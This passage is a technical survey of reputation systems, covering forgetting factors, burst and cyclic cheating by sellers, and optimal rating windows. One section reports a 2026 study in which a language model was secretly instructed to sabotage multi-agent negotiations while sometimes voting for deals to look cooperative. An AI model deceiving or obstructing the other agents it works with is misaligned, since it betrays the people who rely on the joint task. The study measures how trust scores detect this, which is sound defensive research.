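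A weighted average such as FIRE's has no imaginary ratings, so idleness doesn't change the score, because all the weights shrink in the same proportion. But the next rating then counts for much more. With λ at ten days and one sale a day, a seller with an entirely bad record would need 17 honest sales to reach 0.8, but only two if it first waited a month. A window that covers the last 30 days is empty after a month of idleness, for good and bad sellers alike.

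Whether old ratings should lose weight as new ones arrive or as time passes depends on the market. Discounting them as new ratings arrive suits a market where the worry is a seller who disappears until its past is forgotten. Discounting them over time is better where sellers can easily generate ratings, or where an old record may describe an agent that has since changed. A designer could also combine the two, for example by letting ratings fade with time but requiring a minimum number of recent ones before anyone relies on the score.

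### How many cheats a good record allows

The rule makes a large difference to an agent that stops being honest. Suppose camera buyers raise their threshold to 0.8. A seller with 100 good ratings and no bad ones starts cheating every buyer, and continues until buyers refuse to deal with it. Each rating appears before the next sale.

Under the plain beta score, the seller starts at 101/102, or 0.99. After 24 cheats its score is 101/126, or 0.802, so the next buyer still accepts. The 25th cheat lowers the score to 101/127, or 0.795, and buyers stop accepting, so the burst is 25 cheats.

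With a plain average over the last ten ratings, two cheats leave the score at exactly 0.8 and the third lowers it to 0.7, so the burst lasts three cheats. With a beta score and a factor of 0.9, the seller starts at 0.917. The first cheat reduces G from 10 to 9 and raises B to 1, for a score of 10/12, or 0.833. After the second, G is 8.1 and B is 1.9, for a score of 9.1/12, or 0.758, so the burst lasts two cheats.

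The table repeats the calculation for all the rules, and for a seller with 1,000 good ratings. For Regret and FIRE, it assumes one rating a day and scores that range from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Burst after 100 good ratings | Burst after 1,000 good ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full-history average | 26 | 251 |
| Beta score, nothing forgotten | 25 | 250 |
| Regret's weights | 12 | 119 |
| FIRE's weights, λ = 10 days | 3 | 3 |
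| Average of the last 10 ratings | 3 | 3 |
| Beta score, factor 0.9 | 2 | 2 |

If ratings never fade, a seller at this threshold can cheat about once for every four good ratings it has earned. Regret's weights halve that number, but it still grows in proportion to the record, so a patient seller can make it as large as it likes. The last three rules cap it, so beyond a certain point further honest sales add nothing to what the seller can steal before buyers react. If the seller with 1,000 good ratings sells $40 cameras, its buyers would lose $10,000 under the plain beta score and $80 with a factor of 0.9.

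The difference between two cheats and three comes mainly from the beta score's imaginary bad rating, which leaves even a perfect seller closer to the threshold. How the old ratings fade has little effect, since a beta score calculated from the last ten ratings also allows two cheats.

These figures are for the most favourable case, in which buyers discover each cheat at once. If ratings took two weeks to appear and the seller made one sale a day, the burst would grow from two cheats to 15. The ceiling also limits only the number of cheats, not how much each victim loses. Keeping the burst small doesn't help much if the seller can quickly raise its score back above the threshold and cheat again.

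### What forgetting costs honest agents

A score with a short memory reacts quickly to any bad rating, whether it comes from a cheat or from bad luck. ElSalamouny and colleagues give the example of an agent with five successes in a row. Its plain beta score is 0.86, and a single failure reduces it to 0.75. With a factor of 0.5, the score is 0.75 after the five successes, and the failure reduces it to about 0.5. The agent has succeeded in five of six dealings but now has about the same score as an agent with no history.

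Even a more moderate factor can do serious harm. Suppose an honest camera seller describes everything accurately but loses one parcel in ten to a careless courier, and gets a bad rating each time. After 1,000 sales, this seller's plain beta score is close to 0.90 and hardly moves. A run of bad luck long enough to take it below 0.8 is practically impossible.

With a factor of 0.9, the same seller's score averages 0.833 with a standard deviation of 0.057, and it is below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. Two lost parcels close together are usually enough to push it below 0.8. Two bad ratings also stopped the cheat in the last example, so the score can't be used to tell the two sellers apart.

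That calculation assumes that some buyers keep dealing with the seller when its score is low. If every buyer obeys the threshold, a seller that falls below it gets no new ratings. If old ratings lose weight only as new ones arrive, its score then stays where it is, so two lost parcels could put an honest seller out of business for good.

The next table shows the burst of a cheat with 1,000 good ratings and the share of the time the honest seller would spend below the threshold.

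| Rule | Threshold | Burst | Honest seller below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta score, nothing forgotten | 0.8 | 250 | practically never |
| Beta score, factor 0.98 | 0.8 | 11 | less than 1% |
| Average of the last 10 ratings | 0.8 | 3 | 7% |
| Beta score, factor 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | about 25% |
| Beta score, factor 0.9 | 0.7 | 3 | 2–3% |

Moving from no forgetting to a factor of 0.98 is clearly worthwhile in this market, because it removes most of the burst and barely hurts the honest seller. Lowering the factor to 0.9 prevents another nine cheats, but buyers then refuse the honest seller a quarter of the time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many cheats there are, how much each one costs, and how much an honest seller loses when buyers turn it away.

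The last row suggests that much of the damage comes from the threshold. At 0.8, it is so close to the honest seller's average score of 0.833 that small fluctuations can push the score below it. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 allows only one more cheat in a burst and removes about nine tenths of the refusals. But it would also admit a seller who cheats one buyer in five at random, whose average score is 0.75. A designer needs some idea of how often honest agents fail before choosing either number.

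### When behaviour changes by chance

So far the honest seller has had a fixed failure rate, so forgetting old ratings only discards useful evidence. Forgetting should do better when a seller's conduct changes. ElSalamouny and colleagues worked out when it improves predictions and when it makes them worse.

They describe an agent with a hidden Markov model. The agent is in one of several states that observers can't see, and each state has its own probability of a good outcome. After each dealing, the agent may move to another state, with fixed probabilities. A web service that alternates between normal running and overload could be modelled this way. They then derive an exact formula for the long-run error of a beta score with a forgetting factor. The error is the expected squared difference between the score and the true probability that the next dealing will go well.

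The worked example has four states, in which the agent succeeds with probability 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The agent stays in its current state with probability s and otherwise moves to one of the other three with equal probability.

If s is below 0.5, the error is smallest when the factor is as close to 1 as possible. The agent changes state so often that its latest results are a poor guide to the next one, and its long-run average is a better guide. At s = 0.25, all four states are equally likely next, whatever the current state. The chance of success is then always 0.5, and a score that weights all past results equally will eventually converge to that value.

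If s is between 0.5 and 1, the agent tends to stay in the same state for a while, and some forgetting helps. It stays for ten dealings on average at s = 0.9, and for a hundred at s = 0.99. Too low a factor leaves too few ratings to measure the current state, while too high a factor mixes in ratings from earlier states. The error is particularly sensitive to the factor for very stable agents, with s above 0.9. If s is 1, the agent never changes, and forgetting nothing is again best.

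ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that forgetting makes sense only when changes in conduct are fairly rare. They quote a rule of thumb from Buchegger and Le Boudec, who suggest a factor of 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of dealings over which conduct can be expected to stay the same. This sets the effective memory equal to m, but ElSalamouny and colleagues point out that the rule comes with no method for estimating m.

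The analysis is a good guide for services whose quality drifts or breaks down, but a poor one for opportunistic agents, because it assumes that agents change state at random, regardless of their score. The formula also doesn't apply when the states follow one another in a fixed cycle, and the authors doubt that a probabilistic analysis is the right tool for agents that behave cyclically. A factor that minimizes the average prediction error may still allow a large burst of cheating, because 25 dishonest dealings after 1,000 honest ones have little effect on the average.

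### Letting the record set the discount

If the best factor depends on how often an agent changes, the trust model could try to learn a separate one for each agent. Wang and colleagues propose a way to do this, called trust in history, which replaces the hand-set factor with a multiplier that depends on how well the agent's past has predicted its present.

The buyer tests its own record of a seller as it would test an adviser's predictions. After each new batch of dealings, it compares the share of good outcomes with the share in the old record and calculates an accuracy, q, which is 1 minus the typical error of the prediction. It then adds q parts of favourable evidence and 1 − q parts of unfavourable evidence to a running tally of the record's reliability. A batch counts for less if either the old record or the new one contains too little evidence to be certain. The buyer multiplies the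 old evidence by the favourable share of the tally.

Suppose 90% of a seller's past ratings are good. The accuracy is 0.88 if the next batch has nine good ratings and one bad, but 0.34 if it has two good and eight bad. The multiplier starts at 0.9, but this starting value counts as only one unit of evidence, so early results move it easily. One batch like the second could reduce it to as little as 0.62. The model then relies much less on the old ratings, and its estimate of the seller becomes less certain.

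With this method, the designer doesn't have to guess how changeable the agents will be. In simulations, it gave accurate estimates for agents that often change their behaviour. The method was also tested on data from Amazon's marketplace.

In another part of the same work, they compared fixed discounts on several patterns of behaviour among referrers, who advise a buyer about a seller. Fast forgetting best predicted what they call a scam artist, which is good for the first half of the simulation and bad for the second, as one would expect. It also did well for agents with a fixed probability of being good, which seems to contradict ElSalamouny and colleagues. This is probably because the buyer had 50 dealings with the seller in every period against which to check the referrer's advice. Each judgement of the referrer was therefore fairly precise, and discarding the earlier ones lost little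 information. A buyer who learns from one camera at a time would lose more by discarding earlier judgements.

The self-adjusting discount has a weakness against opportunistic sellers. When a seller has been honest for a long time, its past ratings have predicted its later ones well, so the model gives them more weight, even though this seller has the most to gain from a sudden change. The multiplier falls only after the new conduct appears in the ratings, and one bad batch hardly changes it if the account already contains many accurate predictions. The scam artist in the simulation doesn't exploit this weakness, because it turns bad at a fixed date whatever its score.

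### Four factors tested on language models

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, the 2026 study, shows how much the factor matters when language models negotiate. Five models negotiated with one another over 20 games, and one of them had secret instructions to prevent any agreement. After each game, a program turned the honest models' observations into beta scores.

The program changed the original rule in two ways. First, all the observations one model reported about another in a game added up to one unit of evidence, so a long list of complaints could not overwhelm the record. Second, the program applied the forgetting factor after every game, even one that produced no evidence about a particular model, so evidence faded with time, measured in games. With the factor of 0.9 used in play, the total evidence stayed below ten units and every score stayed between 1/12 and 11/12.

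To see whether 0.9 was a good choice, the authors recalculated the scores from the models' reported evidence using three other factors. Detection in the table is the share of assessments in which an honest model trusted the saboteur less than it trusted every other honest model. Misidentification is the average share of those other honest models that the assessing model trusted less than it trusted the saboteur. Separation is the gap between its average trust in the other honest models and its trust in the saboteur.

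| Forgetting factor | Detection | Misidentification | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 3.9% | 0.178 |
| 0.7 | 89.8% | 2.5% | 0.218 |
| 0.9 | 91.0% | 2.0% | 0.271 |
| 1.0 | 89.8% | 2.0% | 0.296 |

A factor of 0.9 gave the best detection, but only by 1.2 percentage points over 0.7 and over no forgetting. The choice of language model mattered far more. With the factor fixed at 0.9, detection ranged from 74.4% to 98.0%, depending on the model and its instructions. The clearest result is that a very short memory makes the scores less useful. With a factor of 0.5, scores stayed close to their starting value, which was also 0.5, and the gap between the saboteur and the other agents was the narrowest of the four settings.

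A similar check covered two other methods, in which the language model judged how trustworthy each counterpart had been in the latest game. The new score was a weighted average of the old score and that judgement. Giving the old score a weight of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 produced detection rates of 85.0%, 88.0% and 92.2%, so slow forgetting again ranked the agents better, but this time it narrowed the separation from 0.327 to 0.207. The score starts at an arbitrary 0.5 and, with a weight of 0.9, moves only a tenth of the way towards each new judgement, so the starting value still makes up 12% of the score after 20 games. In the beta score, by contrast, slow forgetting lets evidence build up and outweigh the starting value.

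The saboteur had the same goal and instructions in all 20 games, though it could vote for a deal now and then to look cooperative. Adversaries that adapt are left to future work. The recalculated scores also had no effect on play, so no agent could react to them. A long memory did well, as one would expect when an agent's goal is fixed. The results therefore measure how much forgetting hurts in that case, but they can't show how much it would help against a negotiator that cooperated for ten games and then began to obstruct.

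## Agents that cheat in cycles

A seller can stay in business for years by cheating in cycles instead of in one burst. The damage then depends mostly on how many honest dealings the seller needs to make up for one cheat.

In *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, Salehi-Abari and White formally modeled this pattern. Their con-man at first followed a fixed cycle, such as ten honest dealings and then one cheat. In their later proofs, it watches its score instead. It deals honestly until the score reaches a threshold T, cheats once, and repeats this for as long as it likes. Salehi-Abari and White don't expect a trust model to spot the con-man before its first cheat, but they want it to stop the same trick from working repeatedly.

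### What the con-man needs to know

Salehi-Abari and White call a trust model vulnerable if an agent can cheat like this and still count as trustworthy. They grade the vulnerability by what the attacker has to know:

- Low-level: the attack works only for some settings of the model's parameters, and the attacker must know them.
- Medium-level: the attack works for any settings, but the attacker must know them.
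- High-level: the attack works for any settings, and the attacker doesn't need to know them.

The parameters are settings such as FIRE's λ. They don't include the threshold T, because in the proofs the con-man chooses it. A real con-man would have to find out what score buyers insist on, or aim for a higher score to be safe, which would take more honest dealings per cheat.

The difference between medium and high matters most where each agent keeps private scores of the others, as in Regret and FIRE. On a site that publishes scores, the con-man can look up its own score and cheat whenever that score is high enough.

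### Recovery cost with a full history

Suppose a seller has n ratings, g of them good, and a plain beta score of exactly T, so that g + 1 = T(n + 2). It cheats once and then deals honestly k times. Its score is back at T when

(g + 1 + k) / (n + 3 + k) = T.

Replacing g + 1 with T(n + 2) and cancelling leaves k = T(1 + k), so

recovery cost = T / (1 − T).

To keep its score at a threshold of 0.8, an agent needs 4 honest dealings per cheat. It needs 9 at 0.9 and 19 at 0.95. These numbers don't depend on the length of its record. A seller with seven good ratings and one bad one scores 8/10. A cheat lowers its score to 8/11, or 0.727, and four honest sales bring it back to 12/15, or 0.8. A seller with 799 good ratings and 199 bad ones also scores 0.8. A single cheat or honest sale hardly changes its score, and it still needs four honest sales to return to 0.8 after a cheat.

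A full history therefore doesn't stop steady cheating. At a threshold of 0.8, the con-man can cheat one buyer in five forever. When the formula gives a fraction, such as 2.33 at a threshold of 0.7, the con-man needs two honest dealings in some cycles and three in others.

### Recovery cost when old ratings fade

On the scale from −1 to 1 that Regret and FIRE use, a threshold of 0.8 becomes 0.6 and a cheat counts as −1. For Regret, Salehi-Abari and White prove that

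recovery cost < (1 + T) / (1 − T),

which is again 4 when T is 0.6. In fact, the bound equals the beta score's recovery cost at every threshold once both are on the same scale. In a long record, Regret gives neighbouring ratings almost equal weight, so the honest dealings after a cheat count for only slightly more than the cheat itself. With one rating a day, the cost is about 3.3 after ten ratings and 3.99 after a thousand.

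FIRE's weights fade much faster. If there is one dealing per unit of time,

recovery cost = λ ln((T + 1 − 2e^(1/λ)) / (T − 1)) − 1.

This gives about 3.2 honest dealings for a λ of 9.5 and 1.9 for a λ of 2, both with T at 0.6. The reason is easier to see on a scale from 0 to 1, where the threshold is 0.8. With λ at 9.5, old ratings lose a tenth of their weight at each new dealing. One act of cheating lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.72, which increases its distance from a perfect 1 from 0.2 to 0.28. Each honest dealing then reduces that distance by a tenth, to 0.252, 0.227, 0.204 and 0.184. The con-man is almost back at the threshold after three honest dealings and above it after four.

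With λ at 2, a single cheat cuts the score sharply, to 0.49, but the next two honest dealings carry enough weight to restore it. As λ grows, older dealings lose weight more slowly, and the number of honest dealings needed to restore the score rises towards 4, the number needed with a full history.

*An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) reports the same weakness in two earlier models for networks of connected devices. Both give more weight to recent scores, so an attacker can recover its reputation with a few good transactions.

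### Yu and Singh's model

Salehi-Abari and White also analysed a model by Yu and Singh that is older than the one Kerr and Cohen tested. Its score starts at 0 on the scale from −1 to 1. Once the score is positive, an honest dealing moves it a fraction α of the remaining distance to 1, which multiplies that distance by 1 − α. A cheat lowers the score by an amount that depends on β, a number between −1 and 0. If the score is high enough to stay above zero, the cheat divides the distance to 1 by 1 + β. The con-man has recovered when its honest dealings cancel this out, so

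recovery cost = ln(1 + β) / ln(1 − α).

The same formula holds when the cheat takes the score below zero, though the proof is longer. The formula doesn't include the threshold T, so raising T makes the con-man work longer before its first cheat but not before later ones. The designer can still make it work longer before later cheats by choosing a small α and a β close to −1.

The table puts the results on one scale, with thresholds between 0 and 1. The last column shows the grade in Salehi-Abari and White's theorems.

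| Rule | Honest dealings per cheat at 0.8 | At 0.9 | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta score, nothing forgotten | 4 | 9 | High |
| Regret | just under 4 | just under 9 | High |
| FIRE, λ = 9.5 | 3.2 | 6.1 | Medium |
| FIRE, λ = 2 | 1.9 | 3.0 | Medium |
| Yu and Singh, α = 0.1, β = −0.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | Medium |
| Yu and Singh, α = 0.05, β = −0.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | Medium |

Salehi-Abari and White grade FIRE inconsistently. The introduction to their proofs lists it among the models that a con-man can exploit without knowing the parameters, which would make it high-level, but they grade it medium in their theorem because the formula contains λ. High seems right by their own definition. Whatever λ is, a con-man never needs more than (1 + T)/(1 − T) honest dealings to recover under FIRE, so it can put in that many and be sure of recovering without knowing λ.

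The proofs for Regret, FIRE and the beta score also assume that the score before each cheat equals T, a simplification that Salehi-Abari and White say needs further study. The score is usually a little higher, because an agent can't complete a fraction of a dealing. Starting higher only makes recovery easier, so the models remain vulnerable, but the figures are slightly off. With λ at 9.5 and a threshold of 0.8, a con-man that cheats as soon as it can needs four, three and three honest dealings in turn, an average of 3.3, while the formula gives 3.2.

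### Small bursts, cheap repairs

Forgetting old ratings shortens a seller's first run of cheats but lets it cheat more often afterward. With a trust threshold of 0.8, a seller with 1,000 good ratings can cheat 250 times in a row under the plain beta score before it loses buyers' trust. Under FIRE with λ at 2, it can cheat only once. After that, it can cheat one buyer in three under FIRE, compared with one in five when the full history counts.

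If the seller stays in business and buyers keep dealing with it, both rules will have let through about 500 cheats after 1,500 more sales. From then on, the short memory lets through more in total. A designer who mainly fears sellers that turn bad and leave should care more about the burst, while how hard it is to recover a good rating matters more for sellers that stay.

Neither a cumulative average nor an average that gives recent data more weight reliably exposes an attacker that alternates between good and bad behavior. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) describes an attacker that corrupts a network's data only in some periods. If a check every 50 time slots accepts the data whenever the score is at least zero, the attacker passes at slots 100, 250, 350, 400, 450 and 500 under both averages.

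### The effect of the imaginary ratings

A beta score with a forgetting factor behaves a little differently from FIRE because it includes two imaginary ratings. With a factor of 0.9 and a long record, these make up two of the 12 units of evidence. To score 0.8, a seller needs 9.6 good units. One of those is imaginary, so the seller's 10 units of real ratings must average 0.86.

At that point the seller has 1.4 bad units among its real ratings. A cheat raises this to 2.26, and each honest sale then cuts it by a tenth. Returning to 1.4 takes 4.5 honest sales, compared with 3.2 under a weighted average that fades at the same rate and 4 under a full history.

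The agent needs more honest sales because the imaginary ratings have in effect raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.86. A full-history average with a threshold of 0.86 would require 6.1 honest sales per cheat. So for the same standard of conduct, an agent still needs fewer honest sales to repair its rating when older ratings count for less.

The effect grows as the threshold approaches the highest score a seller can reach. With a factor of 0.7, that score is 0.81, and at a threshold of 0.8 a seller needs almost eight honest sales to make up for one cheat. An honest seller that loses one parcel would need just as many.

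### When buyers refuse to deal

These figures all hold only if someone will deal with the con-man while its score is below the threshold. If every buyer refuses, it must first raise its score high enough that cheating won't take it below the threshold.

Under a full history, this makes no difference in the long run. The con-man still needs four honest dealings per cheat to keep its score at a threshold of 0.8. Under a weighted average that loses a tenth of its weight at each dealing, it must reach 0.89 before it can cheat without falling below 0.8, and getting back to 0.89 takes 5.6 honest dealings. With λ at 2, it can't cheat even once without falling below the threshold, since one cheat takes a perfect score to 0.61.

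So if buyers strictly obey the threshold, a short memory makes cyclic cheating less profitable, but it also shuts out an honest seller after a single accident. Buyers in real markets probably fall somewhere between strictly obeying the threshold and ignoring it. A seller with a poor score may still find customers by cutting its prices or by selling to people who don't check. The easier it is to find such customers, the more a short memory helps the con-man.

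### The simulations

Salehi-Abari and White first tested the fixed-cycle con-man in simulations of 400 dealings between two agents. The con-man dealt honestly 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 times before each cheat.

Under Regret, the con-man's score settled at 0.66, 0.81, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.95 respectively, on a scale from −1 to 1. Under FIRE, with λ at about 7.2, the score of the con-man with the shortest cycle moved between 0.56 and 0.73. With the longest cycle, the score never fell below 0.74 and came close to 1 before each cheat. Under Yu and Singh's model, with α at 0.05 and β at −0.5, the con-men with 20 or more honest dealings per cheat ended up trusted. This fits the formula they derived later, which gives 13.5 as the number of honest dealings needed to make up for one cheat.

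In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, Salehi-Abari and White then let the con-man calculate how many honest dealings it needed to restore its score after a cheat. In Yu and Singh's model, the number ranged from 2.1 to 17.0 across four settings, and was highest where a cheat lowered the score much more than an honest dealing raised it. For FIRE, with T at 0.8, the number rose from 4.4 to 5.8, 7.0 and 7.8 with each doubling of λ from 4 to 32. Salehi-Abari and White describe this growth as linear with each doubling, but under the formula the number levels off and can never pass 9.

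A T of 0.8 on Regret's scale corresponds to 0.9 on the beta score's, and at these values both have a cost of 9. Setting T to 0.8 for both makes Regret look more than twice as strict, because the reported costs are then 9 for Regret and 4 for the beta score.

The simulated victim copied the con-man's last move, cooperating after an honest dealing and cheating after a cheat, regardless of the con-man's score. The experiments therefore confirm the arithmetic, but they can't show how much a con-man would earn from buyers who used the score to decide.

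### When the score is simply right

Some of these results may not count against the trust models. A threshold of 0.8 on a full-history average is designed to accept any seller that is honest with four buyers in five, and the con-man meets that standard. In the Regret simulation, the score of the con-man with five honest dealings per cheat settled at 0.66, close to its true average of 0.67 on that scale.

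Salehi-Abari and White say they have seen this attack on eBay, and give the example of a seller who ships 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month. A buyer has a 2% chance of getting a faulty one, whether the seller includes them deliberately or buys from a careless factory. If the faulty microphones go to buyers at random and each victim loses the same amount, the seller's score correctly reflects a buyer's odds in both cases.

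*A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) explains how attackers exploit tolerance for errors in systems where users pass pieces of a video to one another. Most trust models allow for pieces that a bad connection has damaged, so a malicious user can alternate between clean and corrupted pieces and stay above the trust threshold. A designer can't remove this tolerance without punishing honest mistakes.

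The score fails when it doesn't reflect how often an agent cheats. In one simulation of Yu and Singh's model, the con-man needed 2.1 honest dealings per cheat to regain its score and rounded this up to 3. The surplus built up over the cycles until its score before each cheat reached 1, the highest possible, although it was cheating in a quarter of its dealings. With α at 0.05 and β at −0.5, the same formula would give an almost perfect score to an agent that cheats once in 21 dealings, while the score of one that cheats once in 11 would keep falling. Buyers would trust only the first agent, despite the small difference in conduct.

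An accurate average can also mislead buyers about the next dealing. The con-man's score is highest just before the agent cheats and lowest just before it begins a run of honest dealings. A buyer who waited for a high score would therefore be cheated more often than the average suggests.

Value imbalance causes a similar problem. In another of Salehi-Abari and White's examples, a baker orders 50 kg of flour a day from a mill and doubles the order after ten good deliveries. The mill then sends 100 kg of bad flour, the baker goes back to ordering 50 kg, and the cycle starts again. Only one delivery in eleven is bad, but a sixth of the flour is. Jøsang and Ismail's design allows ratings for larger sales to count for more, which would correct the score in this case.

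Whether cheating pays is a separate question from whether the score is accurate. In *DART*, Salehi-Abari and White later added to their definition of vulnerability the condition that the attacker must also gain more than trustworthy agents do. If an honest camera sale earns $10 and a cheat earns $40, a con-man who cheats one buyer in five averages $16 a sale. The plain beta score is still vulnerable under the new definition if every seller above the threshold gets the same amount of business. But if a score of 0.8 attracted only half as many customers as a score near 1, the con-man would earn $8 for every $10 an honest seller earned.

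## Choosing a window that makes honesty pay

A con-man's earnings depend on how much business it loses when its score falls. A designer who knows the size of that loss can look for a window that makes honesty more profitable than lying. *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces* (Aperjis and Johari, 2010) studies this choice.

### One lie and the sales that follow

In the model, a seller offers one item at a time. Each item has a true value between 0 (worthless) and 1 (the best the seller ever offers), and the average value is q. The seller knows the true value, but buyers see only the description and the seller's score, s, which is the average of the last T ratings. They pay the described value multiplied by a premium, b(s), that rises with the score.

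A lie raises today's price and lowers later ones. The seller weighs those later losses by its patience, δ, a number between 0 and 1. Income from the next sale is worth δ times as much to the seller as income now, income from the sale after that is worth δ² times as much, and so on. Patience also reflects the chance that the seller will still be trading, so a seller with a one-in-ten chance of leaving after each sale can't have a δ above 0.9.

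If d is the gap between a good and a bad rating, one bad rating lowers the score by d/T and stays in the window for T sales. A longer window therefore makes the penalty smaller but longer-lasting.

The temptation is greatest when a seller with a perfect score has a worthless item that it could describe as worth 1. Honesty earns nothing on that sale, while lying earns b(1). The seller then loses q × [b(1) − b(1 − d/T)] on average in each of the next T sales. Constant honesty pays if

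q × F(T, δ) ≥ 1,

and, when every sale receives a correct rating,

F(T, δ) = (δ + δ² + … + δ^T) × [b(1) − b(1 − d/T)] / b(1).

F compares the later losses from a lie with the gain from it, for a seller whose future items are all worth 1. When F is higher, a seller still has reason to be honest at a lower average item value.

### A worked example

Suppose b(s) = s², so a seller with a score of 0.9 gets 81% of the price a seller with a perfect score gets. Ratings are 1 or 0, so d is 1.

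Take a seller with a patience of 0.9. When its score is perfect, its best items sell for $100 and its average item sells for $80. With a window of three, a lie that earns $100 lowers its score to 2/3 for the next three sales. Prices fall by 5/9, so it loses about $44 a sale. After discounting, those losses total $108, so the lie doesn't pay. With a window of 20, the score falls to 0.95 and the seller loses $7.80 on each of the next 20 sales. Those losses total $62 after discounting, which is less than the $100 it gains, so the seller lies.

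The table gives F for several windows.

| Window T | F at δ = 0.9 | F at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 1.355 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.80 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 1.76 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 1.55 |

At a patience of 0.9, the best window is three, although four is almost as good. Sellers are then always honest if their average item is worth at least 1/1.355, or 0.74. With a window of 20, the average would have to be 1.30, but no item is worth more than 1, so no seller with this patience is always honest. At a patience of 0.99, the best window is ten, and an average value of 0.56 is enough.

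A very short window deters cheating poorly because a bad rating can't cost the seller more than the full price of each sale. With a window of one, the seller loses all its income from the next sale and nothing after that, while with a window of three it loses 5/9 of its income from the next three sales, or 1.67 sales' worth before discounting. For a window of length T, the undiscounted loss is 2 − 1/T sales' worth, so lengthening the window further adds less and less, and more of the loss falls on later sales, which the seller values less.

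This result depends on the shape of b(s). If prices were proportional to the score, the undiscounted loss would be one sale's worth under every window. The best window would be one, and even that wouldn't keep any seller always honest. Squaring the score makes the first bad rating hurt the seller more than later ones. Cabral and Hortacsu found the same pattern in eBay sales, though the exact curve here is only an illustration.

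Since F never reaches 2 in this example, a seller whose average item is worth 0.5 or less will sometimes lie under every window, however patient the seller is. This includes a seller whose item values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But constant honesty requires telling the truth even about a worthless item, so a seller that falls short of it may still describe most of its items truthfully.

### Patience and quality

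Aperjis and Johari find that longer windows tend to make patient sellers more truthful but higher-quality sellers less truthful. The table shows the effect of patience. A patient seller still cares about the tenth sale after a lie, so spreading the penalty over ten sales doesn't weaken it much.

At any given patience and window, better items make a seller more likely to be honest, because it has more income to lose. But if the designer knows δ, the best window doesn't depend on q, since q only multiplies F. Quality affects the choice of window when the designer knows roughly how good a seller's items are but not how patient the seller is, and wants honesty to pay even for rather impatient sellers. The next table, again for b(s) = s², shows the window that makes honesty pay at the lowest possible patience.

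| Average item value q | Best window | Lowest patience at which the seller is always honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.97 |
| 0.55 | 11 | 0.99 |

Sellers of valuable items lose a lot of income when their score falls, so even fairly impatient ones can have reason to be honest. A short window works best for impatient sellers. Sellers of less valuable items have less to lose and are always honest only if they are very patient, in which case a longer window works better.

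A single window for the whole market therefore favours some sellers over others. Lengthening it from three to ten would make constant honesty worthwhile for sellers with a patience of 0.99 and an average value between 0.56 and 0.61, but no longer worthwhile for sellers with a patience of 0.9 and an average value between 0.74 and 0.90.

### Missing and mistaken ratings

Suppose half of all buyers leave no rating, and the window counts the latest T ratings received. A lie then has an even chance of going unrecorded, but a bad rating stays in the window for twice as many sales on average. For a patient seller, these effects nearly cancel out. At a patience of 0.99, the highest F falls only from 1.80 to 1.72, and the best window shrinks from ten ratings to seven, because seven ratings cover about 14 sales. An impatient seller cares less about the longer penalty. At a patience of 0.9 and a window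 of three ratings, F falls from 1.355 to 1.13, and the average value needed for constant honesty rises from 0.74 to 0.88.

Mistaken ratings do more damage. If every buyer leaves a rating but one rating in ten is wrong, a lie raises the chance of a bad rating by only 80 percentage points, from 10% to 90%. Honest sellers also get some bad ratings, so they earn less and have less to lose by lying. At a patience of 0.9 and a window of three, F is about 1.04, and only sellers with an average value of 0.96 or more are always honest.

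### Buyers who don't adapt

The model's main assumption is that b(s), the premium buyers pay for a score of s, is the same whatever the window. Buyers don't work out how a seller would behave under a given window. The seller's behaviour is the best reply to these buyers, but the buyers might do better by paying a different premium, so the result may not be an equilibrium.

This matters if a designer measures b(s) on a site that shows lifetime averages and then switches to a window of three. After the switch, a score of 2/3 means that one of the last three buyers was unhappy, rather than a third of all buyers. Buyers may well react less strongly to that, so the penalty would be smaller than the calculation assumes.

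*Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models buyers who take a seller's score at face value. The seller offers refurbished phones and can admit that a phone is poor or pass it off as good. The score is an exponentially weighted estimate of how often the seller admits that a poor phone is poor. Every admission counts, but a lie counts only if the buyer discovers and reports it. If the seller lies about half of its poor phones and half of those lies are reported, the score settles around 0.67 instead of the true 0.5.

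The seller gains nothing by managing its score if buyers know the detection rate and correct for it. In that case, when the score adjusts slowly, the seller's best policy is either to be always honest or to lie about every poor phone. If buyers take the score at face value, the seller can profit from the gap between its score and its conduct. When the score adjusts slowly, a steady rate of lying is at least as profitable as alternating between building a reputation and exploiting it. Alternating does raise profits in Arcaklioglu and Eksin's simulations when demand is seasonal, presumably because the seller can build its score in quiet months and use it in busy ones.

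### Lifetime averages and exponential smoothing

In *Evaluation and Design of Online Cooperative Feedback Mechanisms for Reputation Management*, Fan, Tan and Whinston (2005) also assume a fixed buyer response, but in their main model the price is proportional to the score. Ratings are +1 or −1. Under a lifetime average, each new rating matters less than the last, while cheating saves the seller the same amount every time. They prove that the seller is honest until a certain date and dishonest afterwards.

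Suppose an item sells for $100 when the seller has a perfect score, cheating saves the seller $70, and the seller's patience is 0.95. By their formula, the seller is honest for its first 39 sales and cheats from the 40th on.

Their alternative is exponential smoothing, a weighted average with a forgetting factor, f, under which new ratings keep their influence however long the record is. If v is the price at a perfect score and c is the saving from cheating, a seller with no end date is always honest when

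f < (2δv − c) / (2δv − δc).

With the same figures, the limit is 0.97, which corresponds to an effective memory of about 35 ratings.

If the seller knows when it will leave, it cheats in the last sale whatever the factor, and the factor determines how much earlier the cheating starts. This seller would cheat in its last five sales with a factor of 0.9, but only in the last one with any factor below 0.63. So for items of constant value, a lower factor works better because it gives older ratings less weight.

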